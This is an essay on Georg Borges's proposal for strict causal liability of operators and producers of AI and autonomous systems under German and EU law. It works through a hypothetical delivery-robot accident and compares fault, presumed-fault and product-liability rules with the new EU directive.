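# Georg Borges on strict liability for harm caused by AI systems

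## Borges and the liability law he wants to change

Georg Borges is a German professor of civil law and legal informatics, the field where law and computing meet. He studies who should pay when an AI system, or another machine that acts without direct human control, injures people or damages their property. He argues that liability for fault is not enough, and that legislators should add strict liability, under which the victim need only show that the system caused the harm. He would place this liability on the operator (the person or firm that runs the system and benefits from it). He would also place it on the producer, but only where the producer, rather than the operator, has the central role in controlling the risk.

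The thesis comes from the abstract of Borges (2022), *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, a chapter on German and European law. He presents it *de lege ferenda*, as a proposal for what the law should be. German courts have no such general rule to apply today.

### Career and writings

Borges holds a chair in civil law, legal informatics, business law and legal theory at Saarland University. He also directs the university's Institute of Legal Informatics, which works on AI, autonomous systems, data protection and IT security. From 2012 to 2015 he was a judge at the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, an appeal court. These details come from the career summary in Borges (2025), *The legal framework for AI in the European Union*, his slides for a lecture in Tokyo. He has also annotated the German Product Liability Act in an online commentary on IT law that he edits with Marc Hilber.

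Borges's most relevant appointment was to the European Commission's Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, where he served from 2018 to 2020. One of the group's two formations dealt with the existing directive on product liability, and Borges sat in the other, the New Technologies Formation. The contents list of that formation's 2019 report has separate headings for the strict liability of operators and of producers. Because the report is a joint text, its recommendations are not evidence of what Borges would have written alone.

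His own publications run alongside the EU's work. He wrote on self-driving cars a year before the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on civil-law rules for robotics, and his 2025 article deals with a directive that the EU adopted in October 2024. The main texts on liability are these:

- 2016: *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos*, on self-driving cars, in the journal *Computer und Recht*.
- 2018: *Rechtliche Rahmenbedingungen für autonome Systeme*, on the legal framework for autonomous systems in general, in *Neue Juristische Wochenschrift*.
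- 2019: *New liability concepts*, on insurance and compensation funds, in a volume of the Münster Colloquia on EU law.
- 2021: *AI systems and product liability*, a paper for an international conference on AI and law.
- 2022: *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, the chapter with the thesis above, in *Law and Technology in a Global Digital Society*, which he edited with Christoph Sorge.
- February 2023: *Liability for AI Systems Under Current and Future Law*, on the Commission's proposal for a directive on AI liability.
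- April 2023: *The Manufacturer's Liability for AI Systems under Current and Future Law*, on the producer's position under the Commission's proposals.
- 2025: *Die Haftung für Software und KI-Systeme nach der neuen Produkthaftungsrichtlinie*, on the new Product Liability Directive, in *Computer und Recht*.

### Fault, strict liability and defects

The liability law Borges wants to change is spread across several statutes, none written with AI in mind. In the reading list for a 2021 course, *Zivilrechtliche Aspekte der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (Borges, 2021), he told students that he knew of no collection of statutes on the civil law of AI and referred them to general statutes, including the Civil Code, the Road Traffic Act and the Product Liability Act. Each of these three contains one of the bases of liability his argument depends on.

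Liability in German law ordinarily depends on fault. Under § 823(1) of the Civil Code, anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or similar right must compensate for the resulting damage. A cyclist who hits a pedestrian while reading a text message is therefore liable, but not one who hits her because of a sudden and unforeseeable heart attack. Negligence is a failure to take due care, and due care does not require guarding against dangers that no careful person would have foreseen. The victim must usually prove the fault, the injury and the causal link between them. The provision mostly does not cover purely financial losses.

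In some situations the Code still bases liability on fault but reverses the burden of proof, which German lawyers call presumed fault. Their standard example is § 831, on people who use helpers. If a roofer's employee drops a tile on a parked car, the car's owner does not have to prove that the roofer did anything wrong. The roofer has to pay unless he proves either that he took reasonable care in choosing the employee, and in providing equipment and supervision where those were his job, or that the damage would have happened anyway. He is liable for his own presumed carelessness, not the employee's, so he may avoid liability if he has good hiring records. The car's owner then has a claim only against the employee, who may have no money.

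Strict liability does not depend on fault. Under § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper of a car, meaning the person who has it at their disposal for their own purposes, must pay when its operation kills or injures someone or damages property. The keeper must pay even if the brakes fail the day after a flawless inspection, but is excused in cases of force majeure. The German name is *Gefährdungshaftung*, liability for a source of danger. The rationale is that keeping a car is lawful and useful but exposes other people to a risk, so whoever has the benefit should bear the cost. The Civil Code's provision on animals, § 833, combines strict liability with presumed fault. The keeper of a pet dog is strictly liable for a bite, whereas a farmer whose working dog bites can avoid liability by proving proper supervision.

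Product liability lies between fault and strict liability. Under the EU directive of 25 July 1985, a producer must pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and the victim does not have to prove carelessness. If a kettle with bad wiring starts a kitchen fire, the producer is liable even if nobody can identify a mistake at the factory. The idea has American roots. In *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), a case Borges cites in his 2022 chapter, the Supreme Court of California held a producer liable for a defective power tool without proof of negligence.

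Liability then depends on whether the product is defective. As the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *New EU Product Liability Directive Comes Into Force*, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people may expect or that the law requires, and courts consider factors such as its presentation, labelling and foreseeable use. Many lawyers call this liability strict, but Oxford Law Blogs' *Robot Liability* (2018) disputes the label because the producer pays only if the product is found defective. The objection is a good one, at least if one compares the directive with § 7 of the Road Traffic Act, under which the victim of a car accident does not have to show that anything was wrong with the car.

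Directive 2024/2853 replaces the 1985 directive and expressly covers software and AI systems. Germany's implementing statute applies from 9 December 2026, after a vote in the Bundestag in October. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, describes the statute as the first comprehensive revision of German product liability law since 1989. Liability under the new directive still requires a defect.

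Borges's causal liability has no such requirement. It is a form of strict liability, and the notes to his 2022 chapter cite the German scholar Erwin Deutsch, who described *Kausalhaftung* (causal liability) as strict liability in a narrow sense. If a delivery robot knocks a pedestrian over, a claim under § 823 requires that someone was careless, and a claim against the producer under the directive requires a defect. A causal liability claim requires only that the robot caused her injury.

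### What liability rules are for

Liability law moves a loss from the person who suffered it to someone else, which costs money for lawyers, experts and court time. Legal scholars usually justify this on the grounds that the victim should receive compensation and that the prospect of paying should give people a reason to take care. The choice of whom to make liable affects both compensation and care.

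Victims can get compensation only if they can find the defendant and sue, and only up to the amount the defendant can pay. A private user may have neither savings nor insurance. A producer may be on another continent, which is why, as Nicolas reports, the new German rules let victims claim against importers or online platforms in certain cases.

Suppose a producer can take more care by running a software check that costs €100 and cuts the chance of a €20,000 injury from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Expected harm falls from €400 to €200, so the check saves twice what it costs. A producer who would have to pay for the injury has a reason to run it. If the user is liable instead, the victim may still get the €20,000, but the producer loses that reason, and the user, who cannot look inside the software, has no way to run the check. The market might restore the producer's incentive, but only if buyers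 could tell safer systems from riskier ones and would pay more for the safer ones.

In law and economics, the "cheapest cost avoider" is the person who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost. For autonomous products, according to Oxford Law Blogs, that person is clearly the producer, who may even be the only one who can practically avoid accidents. This seems too broad, because the operator of a delivery robot still decides which streets it uses and when, and often whether it is repaired on time. How much of the risk the operator controls differs from one system to the next, and Borges makes the producer's causal liability depend on that degree of control.

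The choice between fault and strict liability also affects incentives. Under a fault rule, a firm that takes due care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no financial reason to run its machines less. Under strict liability, it pays for those accidents too and must weigh their cost against its profits. The American scholar Steven Shavell, whose work Borges cites, made this argument about "activity levels" well before anyone applied it to AI. Strict liability can also discourage useful activity, because a firm that bears every loss but cannot collect every benefit may hold back a machine that would have done more good than harm.

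Firms also have an interest in settled rules, because it is hard to price or insure a risk when nobody knows who bears it. In his Tokyo slides, Borges cites a company survey by the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's technical inspection bodies, in which 90 per cent of firms wanted legal rules on liability for the use of AI. The figure does not show which rules they wanted.

### Autonomous systems and foresight

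Borges refers to autonomous systems in his titles of 2018 and 2022, and to AI systems in those of 2021, 2023 and 2025. In the abstract of another chapter in *Law and Technology in a Global Digital Society*, he describes the two together as a technological basis of the "digital society", without defining either. A definition from acatech, Germany's academy of science and engineering, suits his examples. As the Bavarian research institute bidt words it in *autonomous systems*, a system is autonomous if it can reach a predetermined goal independently, adapting to the situation, without human control or detailed programming.

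His best-known example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. The 2022 chapter cites press coverage of the crash in its first notes, and the Tokyo slides also mention it. The slides list decisions on loans, job applications and health insurance as well. A program that scores loan applicants does not move about in the world as a car does, but both work towards a goal that someone gave them, by steps that nobody wrote out for each case.

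Some definitions go further than acatech's and require that the system choose its own goals. bidt notes that this contradicts several others, under which people set the goals in advance. The latter definitions are more useful for liability law because there is always a person or firm that set the goal and put the system to work, and the victim can sue them.

An autonomous system's behaviour is hard to foresee partly because of what makes the system autonomous. The programmer of an ordinary machine specifies what it should do in each case, whereas the developer of an autonomous system gives it a goal and a method. Its behaviour then depends on situations the developer may never have imagined.

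Machine learning adds to this. Borges (2026), *KI-Werkzeuge im Jurastudium*, a set of slides for law students at Heidelberg, describes it as statistical pattern recognition. The model picks up typical connections between inputs and outputs from a mass of data, then produces an output that fits the pattern. Nobody writes these connections down as rules, so nobody can check them for bad ones beforehand. Generative systems, which produce text on request, also use chance, and developers set how much through a value called the temperature. More chance makes the output more "creative", in Borges's word, but also leads to invented or unsuitable statements. One slide includes an examiner's account of a term paper in which no citation was correct. Borges was advising students on their coursework, not writing about liability, but the mechanism is the same when a doctor or an engineer reads the output.

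After an accident, the problem is explaining what happened. Botero Arcila (2023), in *AI Liability in Europe*, calls AI systems opaque because the people who receive an output rarely know how the system got there from the input. She also calls them complex because many firms and components contribute to a system, and its behaviour does not follow simply from theirs. A victim may know which machine hurt her but be unable to tell which part failed or whose part it was.

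Such systems can still be predictable in aggregate. A firm with a thousand delivery robots may know quite accurately how many pedestrians they will knock over in a year, but it cannot know which robot will do it, where, or after what chain of computation. An insurer can work with the yearly figure, but it is little help to a pedestrian who has to prove that somebody was careless on one particular afternoon.

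## Why Borges thinks liability for fault and for defects is not enough

Borges's argument depends on a kind of accident in which a machine injures someone although everyone responsible for it took due care. The abstracts of his 2022 chapter and his April 2023 article contain his conclusions. A reconstruction of the reasoning behind them has five steps:

1. An autonomous system can cause harm even if its producer designed and tested it carefully and its operator maintained and supervised it carefully.
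2. Under a fault rule, someone who took due care does not have to pay.
3. The system cannot be liable itself, because German law does not treat it as a legal person.
4. The victim therefore gets nothing, unless a strict liability statute happens to apply to the machine or she can show that it was defective.
5. The loss should not stay with her, so legislators should add a liability that requires neither fault nor a defect.

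A lawyer can accept the first four steps, which are about what happens and what the law is, and still reject the fifth, which is a judgement about who should bear a loss.

### The delivery robot

The following example is hypothetical and does not come from Borges. A parcel firm runs forty delivery robots that travel along the pavement at walking pace and steer by camera. The producer tested the model for two years. The parcel firm services every robot on schedule, and its staff watch the video feeds. One afternoon a hairdresser comes out of a shop carrying a life-size photograph of an empty street for a window display. A robot mistakes the photograph for open pavement, drives on and knocks her down. She breaks her wrist and, because she is self-employed, loses €9,000 in earnings. In this example, no careful engineer would have thought to test for this situation.

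Her claim against the parcel firm under § 823 of the Civil Code fails. She can show that the robot injured her, but the firm did nothing careless, and the employee at the screen had less than a second to react. § 831, on helpers, applies to people. Even if a court extended it to machines, this firm could rebut the presumption of fault. The Road Traffic Act exempts most vehicles that cannot go faster than 20 km/h from its strict liability. (If the robot legally counted as a motor vehicle with an autonomous driving function, the exemption would not apply, the firm would have to pay as keeper, and there would be no gap.)

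She can also sue the producer under § 823. German courts make this easier than an ordinary fault claim by requiring the producer to prove that it met its duties, but this producer can do so. If the robot was as safe as people were entitled to expect, it had no defect, so a product liability claim fails too and the hairdresser bears the €9,000 herself. Under Borges's causal liability, either the parcel firm or the producer would have to pay her.

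### Missing proof and missing fault

Now suppose that the parcel firm had skipped a calibration of the robot's camera, and that a calibrated camera would have recognised the photograph as a photograph. The firm was careless, so it owes her the money. But the only record of the missed calibration is in the firm's maintenance log, which she has never seen. Even if she had the log, she would have to show that the missed calibration caused her loss. In *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the research service of the German parliament (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) expects that victims will often have trouble proving that an operator was careless.

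Borges distinguishes the case of the skipped calibration, where the hairdresser has a claim that she cannot prove, from the original case, where she has no claim, however good her evidence. According to the abstract of his April 2023 article, the Commission's proposals of September 2022 reduced the liability gap, especially in the requirements of proof, but did not close what he calls the "substantive liability gap" in fault-based liability. He saw a need for more ambitious legislation.

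This conclusion seems logically right. Even if the hairdresser in the original case could read all the parcel firm's files, she would learn only that the firm had done everything properly.

### The AI Liability Directive

One of the two proposals, the subject of Borges's February 2023 article, was for a directive on AI liability. The directive would have kept national fault rules but made claims under them easier to prove in two ways.

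One was disclosure of evidence. A victim who suspected that a high-risk AI system had harmed her would first have had to ask the provider, or the firm using the system, for the relevant evidence. If they refused, she could have gone to court with facts that made her claim plausible, and the court could have ordered them to disclose whatever was necessary and proportionate. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed that the defendant had breached its duty of care, unless the defendant proved otherwise.

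The other was a presumption of causation. The victim would have had to show that the defendant was at fault (or rely on the presumption just described) and that the system's output, or its failure to produce one, led to the harm. If it was also reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output or the failure, the court would have presumed that it had. The defendant could again have proved the opposite. For systems that were not high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court thought the link was excessively difficult to prove.

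If the firm had skipped the calibration and the robot counted as high-risk, this would have helped the hairdresser a great deal. The court could have ordered the firm to produce the log, and the firm would then have had to prove that the missed calibration made no difference. In the original case there was no fault, so the presumption would not have helped. The Commission's proposal did include a review, five years after the deadline for national legislation, of whether operators of certain AI systems should be liable without fault.

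The directive never became law. The Commission announced in its work programme of 11 February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Gerhard Wagner, a professor of civil law at Humboldt University in Berlin, agrees with the withdrawal in his written opinion for the Bundestag, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026).

Borges assessed two proposals in 2023, and only the one on product liability was adopted. It makes claims easier to prove against producers, importers and certain others in the supply chain, but not against a firm that merely runs the robot. In a claim against the parcel firm, the hairdresser therefore gets none of the help with proof that the Commission proposed in 2022, and Borges thought even that help was insufficient.

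### When an AI system is defective

Product liability could still close much of the gap if courts were quick to find a defect. German scholars disagree about whether courts should infer one from the harm itself. Borges addressed this question in his 2021 conference paper, *AI systems and product liability*. A note in his 2022 chapter contrasts his position there with that of Friedrich Graf von Westphalen, who treats a system's misbehaviour as a product defect. On Borges's view, then, a harmful output does not by itself prove a defect. A court has to ask what safety people could expect of the system.

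According to another note in *Liability for Autonomous Systems*, an automated vehicle must at least be able to obey the traffic rules. A car that cannot recognise red lights is therefore defective. It is harder to decide whether a car is defective if it recognises red lights in almost all conditions but misses one behind a flapping banner, because it has the required ability and failed on one occasion.

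Suppose that delivery robots injure one person per 100,000 deliveries and human couriers injure two. A court that compared the two would probably find the robots safe enough. A firm making a million robot deliveries a year would still injure about ten people, and none of them could show a defect. If von Westphalen is right, all of them could, and the producer's liability would come close to the causal liability that Borges wants to introduce by statute. Borges reads the present law more narrowly, which makes his reform more necessary. His proposal would matter even on von Westphalen's reading, because product liability does not make anyone liable merely for operating a robot.

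Machines that keep learning after they are sold create a further difficulty. Under the 1985 directive, courts judge a product by the safety people could expect when the producer put it on the market. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that if a robot later teaches itself to take unsafe shortcuts, the victim has to trace that behaviour back to when the robot was put on the market. Whether the victim can do so depends on whether the danger was foreseeable at that time.

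### The 2024 directive

Directive 2024/2853 removes several of these obstacles, starting with the doubt over whether software is a product. The Commission had already said that software is a product, in an answer to a member of the European Parliament published in 1989. German lawyers still disputed this for software without a physical carrier, because the German statute mentions only movable things and electricity. The directive settles the dispute by covering software however the producer supplies it. Free and open-source software remains exempt if its development and supply are not part of a business.

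The directive also changes the date as of which courts judge a product's safety. Under § 8 of the German government's bill to implement it, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a producer who can still supply updates keeps control of the product, and courts judge its safety as of the moment that control ends. Such a producer cannot escape liability by showing that a later update introduced the defect, or that the defect arose because a necessary safety update was missing. Courts must also consider the effects of a product's ability to keep learning.

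In the robot case, this would do more for later victims than for the hairdresser. After her accident, the producer knows that its robots mistake pictures for open space. If it does nothing and another robot drives into a man carrying a film poster six months later, he has a good claim because a safety update was missing.

The directive eases the burden of proof for victims of defective products in much the same way as the AI Liability Directive would have eased it for victims of careless conduct. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the producer to disclose evidence, and if the producer refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes one if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements or obviously malfunctions in normal use. If the product is defective and the harm is typical of the defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the harm. In especially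 complicated cases, the claimant need only show that the defect and the causal link are likely.

The hairdresser's lawyer would probably argue that a robot that drives into a pedestrian has obviously malfunctioned. A court that agreed would presume a defect, and the producer would have to show that the robot was as safe as people could expect. This would bring the law closer to von Westphalen's position, though a producer with good test data could still win.

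Wagner points out an inconsistency in these rules. Under one provision, a product that breaches safety law is defective, while under another it is only presumed to be. He expects the Court of Justice of the EU to decide which applies. The answer matters a lot to AI producers, because a presumption would let them argue that a breach of a technical requirement had not made the system unsafe.

*Die Haftung für Software und KI-Systeme nach der neuen Produkthaftungsrichtlinie* (Borges, 2025) examines the scope of the new Product Liability Directive and its treatment of updates, fact-finding and the burden of proof. In the abstract, Borges calls the concept of a defect the central standard of liability but does not judge the reform as a whole.

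The directive leaves out some harm even when something clearly went wrong. In the *Krone* case, a newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes, and the Court of Justice held that incorrect information of this kind was not a defective product. According to Wagner, the same will apply under the new directive to a chatbot that gives grossly wrong medical advice, even if the user falls ill. He agrees with this result because the concept of a defect is no use for weighing freedom of information against other rights. The directive also excludes property used exclusively for business. Wagner calls it absurd that the owner of a private car hit by the robot could claim for the damage but the owner of a delivery van could not.

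### The German act of 2026

The government sent its bill to the Bundestag on 25 February 2026, and the legal affairs committee heard experts on 13 April. The vote was on the agenda for 8 October, according to Hausding (2026) in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*. The act takes effect on 9 December and covers only products put on the market after that date. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the old law even if it injures someone in 2029, so courts will apply both sets of rules for years.

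The bill drops the old statute's €500 deduction for property damage and its €85 million cap on liability for personal injuries from the same defect. It keeps the defence for development risks, under which a producer is not liable if the state of science and technology made the defect impossible to detect. The directive allows Germany to remove this defence only for particular categories of product and only in the public interest.

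At the hearing, recorded in the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 31. – öffentlichen – Sitzung* (2026), Felix Methmann of the federation of consumer organisations warned that some victims would still get nothing, for example where a producer successfully used this defence. Christiane Wendehorst of the University of Vienna questioned the decision to do no more than the directive requires. She suggested that the general problem of AI liability might have been a reason to go further where EU law permits it. Strict liability for operators seems to be one such area, since the directive is about producers and the supply chain. Introducing a new form of strict liability for producers would be harder, because the Court of Justice treats the product liability rules as exhaustive within their scope.

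### The case for existing law

Many German lawyers doubt that the gap is large enough to need a new form of liability. In the debate on self-driving cars, von Bodungen and Hoffmann argued in 2016 that the existing rules were sufficient, and Wagner and Goeble reached the same conclusion a year later, as Borges records in his notes. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste call the existing regime for producers comprehensive, even before the new directive's additions.

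Courts have adapted fault liability to new technology before. In the fowl pest case of 1968, the Federal Court of Justice shifted the burden of proof to the producer of a contaminated vaccine. In 2024 the Regional Court of Kiel held a platform operator liable for false, damaging information that its software had published about a business. The court reasoned that the operator had deliberately used software that was inadequately trained for such cases. With disclosure and presumptions added, most victims of a careless firm or a defective product should be able to recover damages. The remaining victims are those harmed by firms that did nothing wrong. A careful cycle courier who knocked the hairdresser down would owe her nothing either, and it is not obvious why a firm should pay more for using a robot, particularly if the robot is safer.

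Extra liability also has costs. Rupert Bellinghausen, a lawyer who has defended companies in product cases for thirty years, told the committee that AI's opacity justified easier proof. But he warned that presumptions producers could hardly rebut would push them into settlements and raise premiums and prices. Julian Kulaga, speaking for the chambers of industry and commerce, expected disclosure to create an immense bureaucratic burden. The government estimated that disclosure would cost firms about €26,000 a year across the whole economy, which is hard to reconcile with his prediction. Both were talking about disclosure, not causal liability, under which even a careful firm would have to pay compensation.

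Wagner's most striking evidence is his report that in forty years no producer is known to have used the development-risk defence successfully, and that it has left no gaps worth mentioning. This is good evidence that the defence is rarely decisive, but weaker evidence that victims get compensation. Wagner explains that a product is not defective merely because it lacks safety technology that nobody had when it came onto the market. The hairdresser would therefore lose because there was no defect, before the producer needed any defence, and her case would not appear in his count. He also notes that German courts refuse the defence for manufacturing defects, but this helps victims less with software, where every copy is normally the same and the flaw is usually in the design. Borges's abstracts give no figures on how many people the gap affects.

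Borges and Wagner may not disagree much about proof. Wagner told the committee that legislators should consider extending the new access to evidence to all of liability law, including claims against operators. That would help the hairdresser if the parcel firm had skipped the calibration. If the firm had done the calibration, Borges and a defender of the existing law could agree on every fact of the accident and still disagree about who should bear the €9,000. The defender would regard her injury as bad luck, while Borges would still make the operator or the producer pay.

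## Who should be strictly liable: operator, producer or user

The causal liability Borges proposes falls on the operator. It falls on the producer only if the producer, rather than the operator, has what the abstract of *Liability for Autonomous Systems* calls "the central role in controlling the risks". The abstract does not say that a user who only gives the system a task should be strictly liable.

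The rule leaves unclear whether the operator must still pay when the producer has the central role, which matters a great deal to victims. Borges writes that strict liability should fall on "not only" the operator "but also" the producer, which suggests two defendants. But if the producer controls the risks instead of the operator, it might replace the operator as defendant. His earlier work favours two defendants. Schwartz (2025), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für selbstfahrende Fahrzeuge*, a doctoral thesis on self-driving vehicles, cites Borges's 2016 article for the view that a car's keeper should remain liable alongside the producer.

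### What the victim has to prove

Under causal liability, the hairdresser would have to prove that the robot knocked her down and that the fall broke her wrist. She would not need an engineer to explain why the camera mistook a photograph for open pavement. If she had slipped on ice before the robot reached her, she would get nothing, because the robot would not have caused the injury.

Causation is harder to prove when a person acts on a system's output. If a doctor prescribes a drug that a program suggested and the patient falls ill, the patient may have to show that the doctor would have chosen differently without the suggestion. Causal liability removes the need to prove fault or a defect, but not the need to prove causation, so it would probably help pedestrians hit by self-driving cars more than it would help patients.

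Existing forms of strict liability also have limits. The Road Traffic Act, for example, caps the keeper's liability and makes an exception for force majeure. Diestel explains in *Die Haftung für Unfälle mit autonomen Fahrzeugen* that this exception generally covers an unavoidable hacking attack during the journey, but not a steering error by the car's own system, because nothing outside the car caused the error. Borges's abstract mentions neither a cap nor a force majeure defence. Either would lower operators' costs under his rule but leave some victims with less compensation.

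### Why control matters

If liability is meant to reduce accidents, it should fall on someone who can help prevent them. Zech (2020) describes liability law as an instrument for steering risk and cites Borges's 2016 article on automated vehicles as an example. In a note to the 2022 chapter, Borges calls the controllability of the risk a leading idea behind liability without fault. He cites German authors from as early as 1910 in support, and two later ones, Blaschczok and Köndgen, who disagree.

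According to Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, strict liability presupposes a danger that people cannot control. This is compatible with placing liability on whoever controls the risk if control means influence over the risk as a whole, not the power to prevent each accident. A dog's owner cannot stop every bite, but she decides whether to have a dog, which breed to get and whether to let it off the lead near a playground.

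Suppose the parcel firm has bought its forty robots outright. It chooses their streets and hours, sets their top speed and keeps them indoors when it snows. The producer sends a software update twice a year. The firm has the central role, so it pays the hairdresser her €9,000. It can also make the next accident less likely, for example by keeping the robots out of the shopping street in the afternoon.

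Now suppose the parcel firm rents the robots and the producer steers the whole fleet from a control centre. The producer's software picks every route, the producer changes it every week, and the producer's staff can stop all forty robots at once. The parcel firm's employees only load parcels and type in addresses. Here the producer has the central role and must pay, although the robot had no defect.

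Many real arrangements will be less clear. The parcel firm may choose the streets while the producer decides how the robot interprets what its camera sees. In that case, the photograph deceived the producer's software on a street the parcel firm chose. Borges's wording refers to the risks of the system in general, not to the cause of a particular accident, so a court would have to compare everything the two firms do. This seems the better test, because the hairdresser would still need the engineer if the court asked whose mistake led to the accident.

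### Cars, animals and buildings

Borges compares several existing German liability rules for people who keep dangerous things. The car keeper's liability is closest to what he proposes. Diestel argues that the keeper remains the central figure even when a car has no driver, because the car still brings a danger into traffic. A small child may run in front of a car that is driving perfectly, and the keeper is the person who put the car on the road.

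The rule on animals is a less convenient model. § 833 of the Civil Code made every keeper strictly liable when the Code came into force in 1900. In 1908 the legislature introduced presumed fault for working animals, a concession that mainly helped farmers. The Federal Court of Justice accepted the distinction between pets and working animals as constitutional in 2009. One justification is that pets pose what Mayrhofer calls an "unnecessary" danger, while a farmer needs his animals to earn a living.

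If legislators copied this distinction for machines, the owner of a robot lawnmower would be strictly liable for a neighbour's injured foot, while the parcel firm could avoid paying the hairdresser by producing its service records. The parcel firm should face the stricter rule, because it earns money from the risk and can spread the cost of accidents over thousands of deliveries, which the owner of one lawnmower cannot do.

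§ 836, on buildings, is a rule of presumed fault. If a balcony falls on a passer-by, she has to show that it fell because of faulty construction or poor maintenance. The person who possesses the land as its owner must then compensate her, unless he proves that he took the necessary care. Borges's notes cite commentators who say the rule is meant to solve problems of evidence. A similar rule for robots would help the hairdresser win against a careless parcel firm, but a careful firm would still owe her nothing.

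Borges's abstract refers to "the operator" without separating private from commercial ones, though in the notes he cites another scholar, Schaub, who does separate them. Read literally, the abstract would place the same liability on the lawnmower's owner and the parcel firm. The control criterion could still lead to different results. A private owner who does little more than press a button has less influence than a firm with its own dispatchers, so the producer is more likely to have the central role in the private owner's case. That would spare the private owner only if the producer replaced the operator as defendant instead of joining it.

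The mere user remains under the ordinary fault rules. For autonomous cars, Diestel defines the user as the person who initiates a journey, whether or not they are on board. He rejects strict liability for users but says they must still check the car for obvious problems before it sets off, and must not interfere with the steering or tamper with the system. By analogy, a florist's assistant who puts a bouquet into a delivery robot and enters an address would owe the hairdresser nothing unless he had sent the robot out with a wheel visibly coming off. Making him strictly liable would do little to prevent accidents, since he does not decide how the robot drives or how often the fleet goes out.

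### From self-driving cars to autonomous systems

The central elements of this model predate the 2022 chapter. *Haftung für selbstfahrende Autos* (Borges 2016) dealt with cars, where the keeper was already strictly liable and the open question was the producer's liability. Schwartz counts Borges among those who want strict or causal liability for producers within product liability law. Diestel groups him with Hey, who would put the producer's strict liability into the Road Traffic Act. Where the rule is placed matters because Schwartz doubts that EU law would let Germany regulate producers' liability through its traffic law.

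Schwartz also cites the same page of Borges's article for a claim that seems to conflict with this, that the producer should not be liable for the general risk of operating a car. Both can be true if the producer is liable only for what the driving system does. The producer would then be liable when the software steers into a cyclist, while the keeper would be liable for harm caused by a burst tyre unless the tyre was defective. This is only one way to reconcile the two references, but it would fit Borges's interest in control.

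By 2018 Borges was writing about autonomous systems in general, and German law has no equivalent of the car keeper for most of them, so he needed an argument for making the operator strictly liable too. In the 2022 chapter he cites the 2018 article repeatedly in the notes on animal keepers and again directly after the note on control, which suggests that he had worked out much of the model by 2018.

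The condition for producers is explicit in the 2022 abstract. Neither Schwartz nor Diestel reports such a condition for 2016, although both summarise Borges's position in only a few words. The difference may reflect the wider subject in 2022 rather than a retreat. In a fully self-driving car, the producer's software does all the driving, so the producer will usually meet the condition. Producers of other autonomous machines may not meet it, for example when a farmer trains a weeding robot on his own fields and decides each morning where it goes.

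His most recent statement on the law of AI is more radical but concerns a different question. In the interview *Let's Talk AI with Georg Borges* (Borges and Steffen, 2025), which also appeared in a conference volume in 2026, he calls for "a completely new framework" because the law addresses humans and he expects it to start addressing machines. He regards "e-personhood", or whether a machine can be a legal subject, as the most far-reaching issue. If legislators accepted e-personhood, he says, your computer might be your boss or own the shares of your company.

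Borges does not say in the interview whether they should accept it, or discuss who should pay for accidents. Legal personality would let the hairdresser sue the robot, but she would gain nothing unless somebody had given the robot money or insurance. The interview therefore gives no reason to think he has abandoned the operator and the producer as defendants.

### Three other rules for operators

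The Expert Group on Liability for New Technologies, to which Borges belonged, also recommended strict liability for operators in 2019. The recommendation applied to technologies that are used outside private surroundings and can typically cause significant harm, with delivery robots mentioned as candidates. The group defined the operator as the person who controls the risk and benefits from the operation. It saw no need to make machines legal persons.

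The group recognised that a system can have more than one operator. It used "frontend operator" for the person who mainly decides on the use of the technology and benefits from it, and "backend operator" for the one who continuously defines the technology's features and provides essential support. If a system has both, the one with more control over the risks should be strictly liable. In the robot example, this would be the parcel firm if it chooses the streets and hours, and the producer if it steers the fleet.

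The results are the same as under Borges's rule, but the reasoning differs. The Expert Group would make the producer strictly liable here because it acts as a backend operator, not because it made the robot. If a separate software company steered the fleet, the group's definition would cover that company directly. Borges's abstract names only the operator and the producer, so he would have to count the software company as one of them. Any statute needs to define "operator". Borges makes a similar point in a note about Gless and Janal, who want comprehensive strict liability for what he calls an "undefined" operator.

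In October 2020, the European Parliament adopted a draft regulation with the same two types of operator, but without the group's method of choosing between them. All operators of a high-risk system would have been jointly and severally liable, so the victim could have claimed the whole sum from any one of them. The operators could then have divided the loss according to their degree of control. An annex would have listed the high-risk systems. Operators of other systems could have avoided liability by proving that they had chosen a suitable system, monitored it and installed the available updates.

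The hairdresser's position would have depended almost entirely on whether that annex listed delivery robots. If it did, she could have claimed from the parcel firm, possibly even where the producer steered the fleet, since a frontend operator needed only "a degree of control". Otherwise the firm, having been careful, would have had a good defence, and she would have been no better off. The draft left backend operators who were also producers to the product liability directive, so she would still have had to prove a defect to claim from this producer, whereas Borges would make the producer liable without one.

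In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a 2025 study for the Parliament's legal affairs committee, Andrea Bertolini proposed strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single responsible operator. Under such a rule, the operator held liable will sometimes have had little influence on the accident, but the victim has only one defendant to sue, and a court can compensate her without first examining how two companies divided their work.

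### Wagner's objection

Gerhard Wagner thinks these proposals focus on the wrong party. In *Robot Liability* and other writings, he argues that the safety of a conventional machine depends on both the producer and the user. A car needs good brakes and a driver who presses them in time. When software takes over the driving, the user can no longer prevent an accident by being careful, so liability should mainly target the producer. Wagner does not conclude that producers should pay for every accident, and Diestel lists him among those who would keep the present system.

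Lutz, as Schwartz reports, takes the opposite view and would leave responsibility with the car's keeper alone, because the keeper decides whether and how much the car drives. Wagner and Lutz each identify a real form of influence. Under Borges's criterion, liability depends on which of them matters more for the system in question. Where Wagner is right about who has control, Borges would make the producer liable even without a defect.

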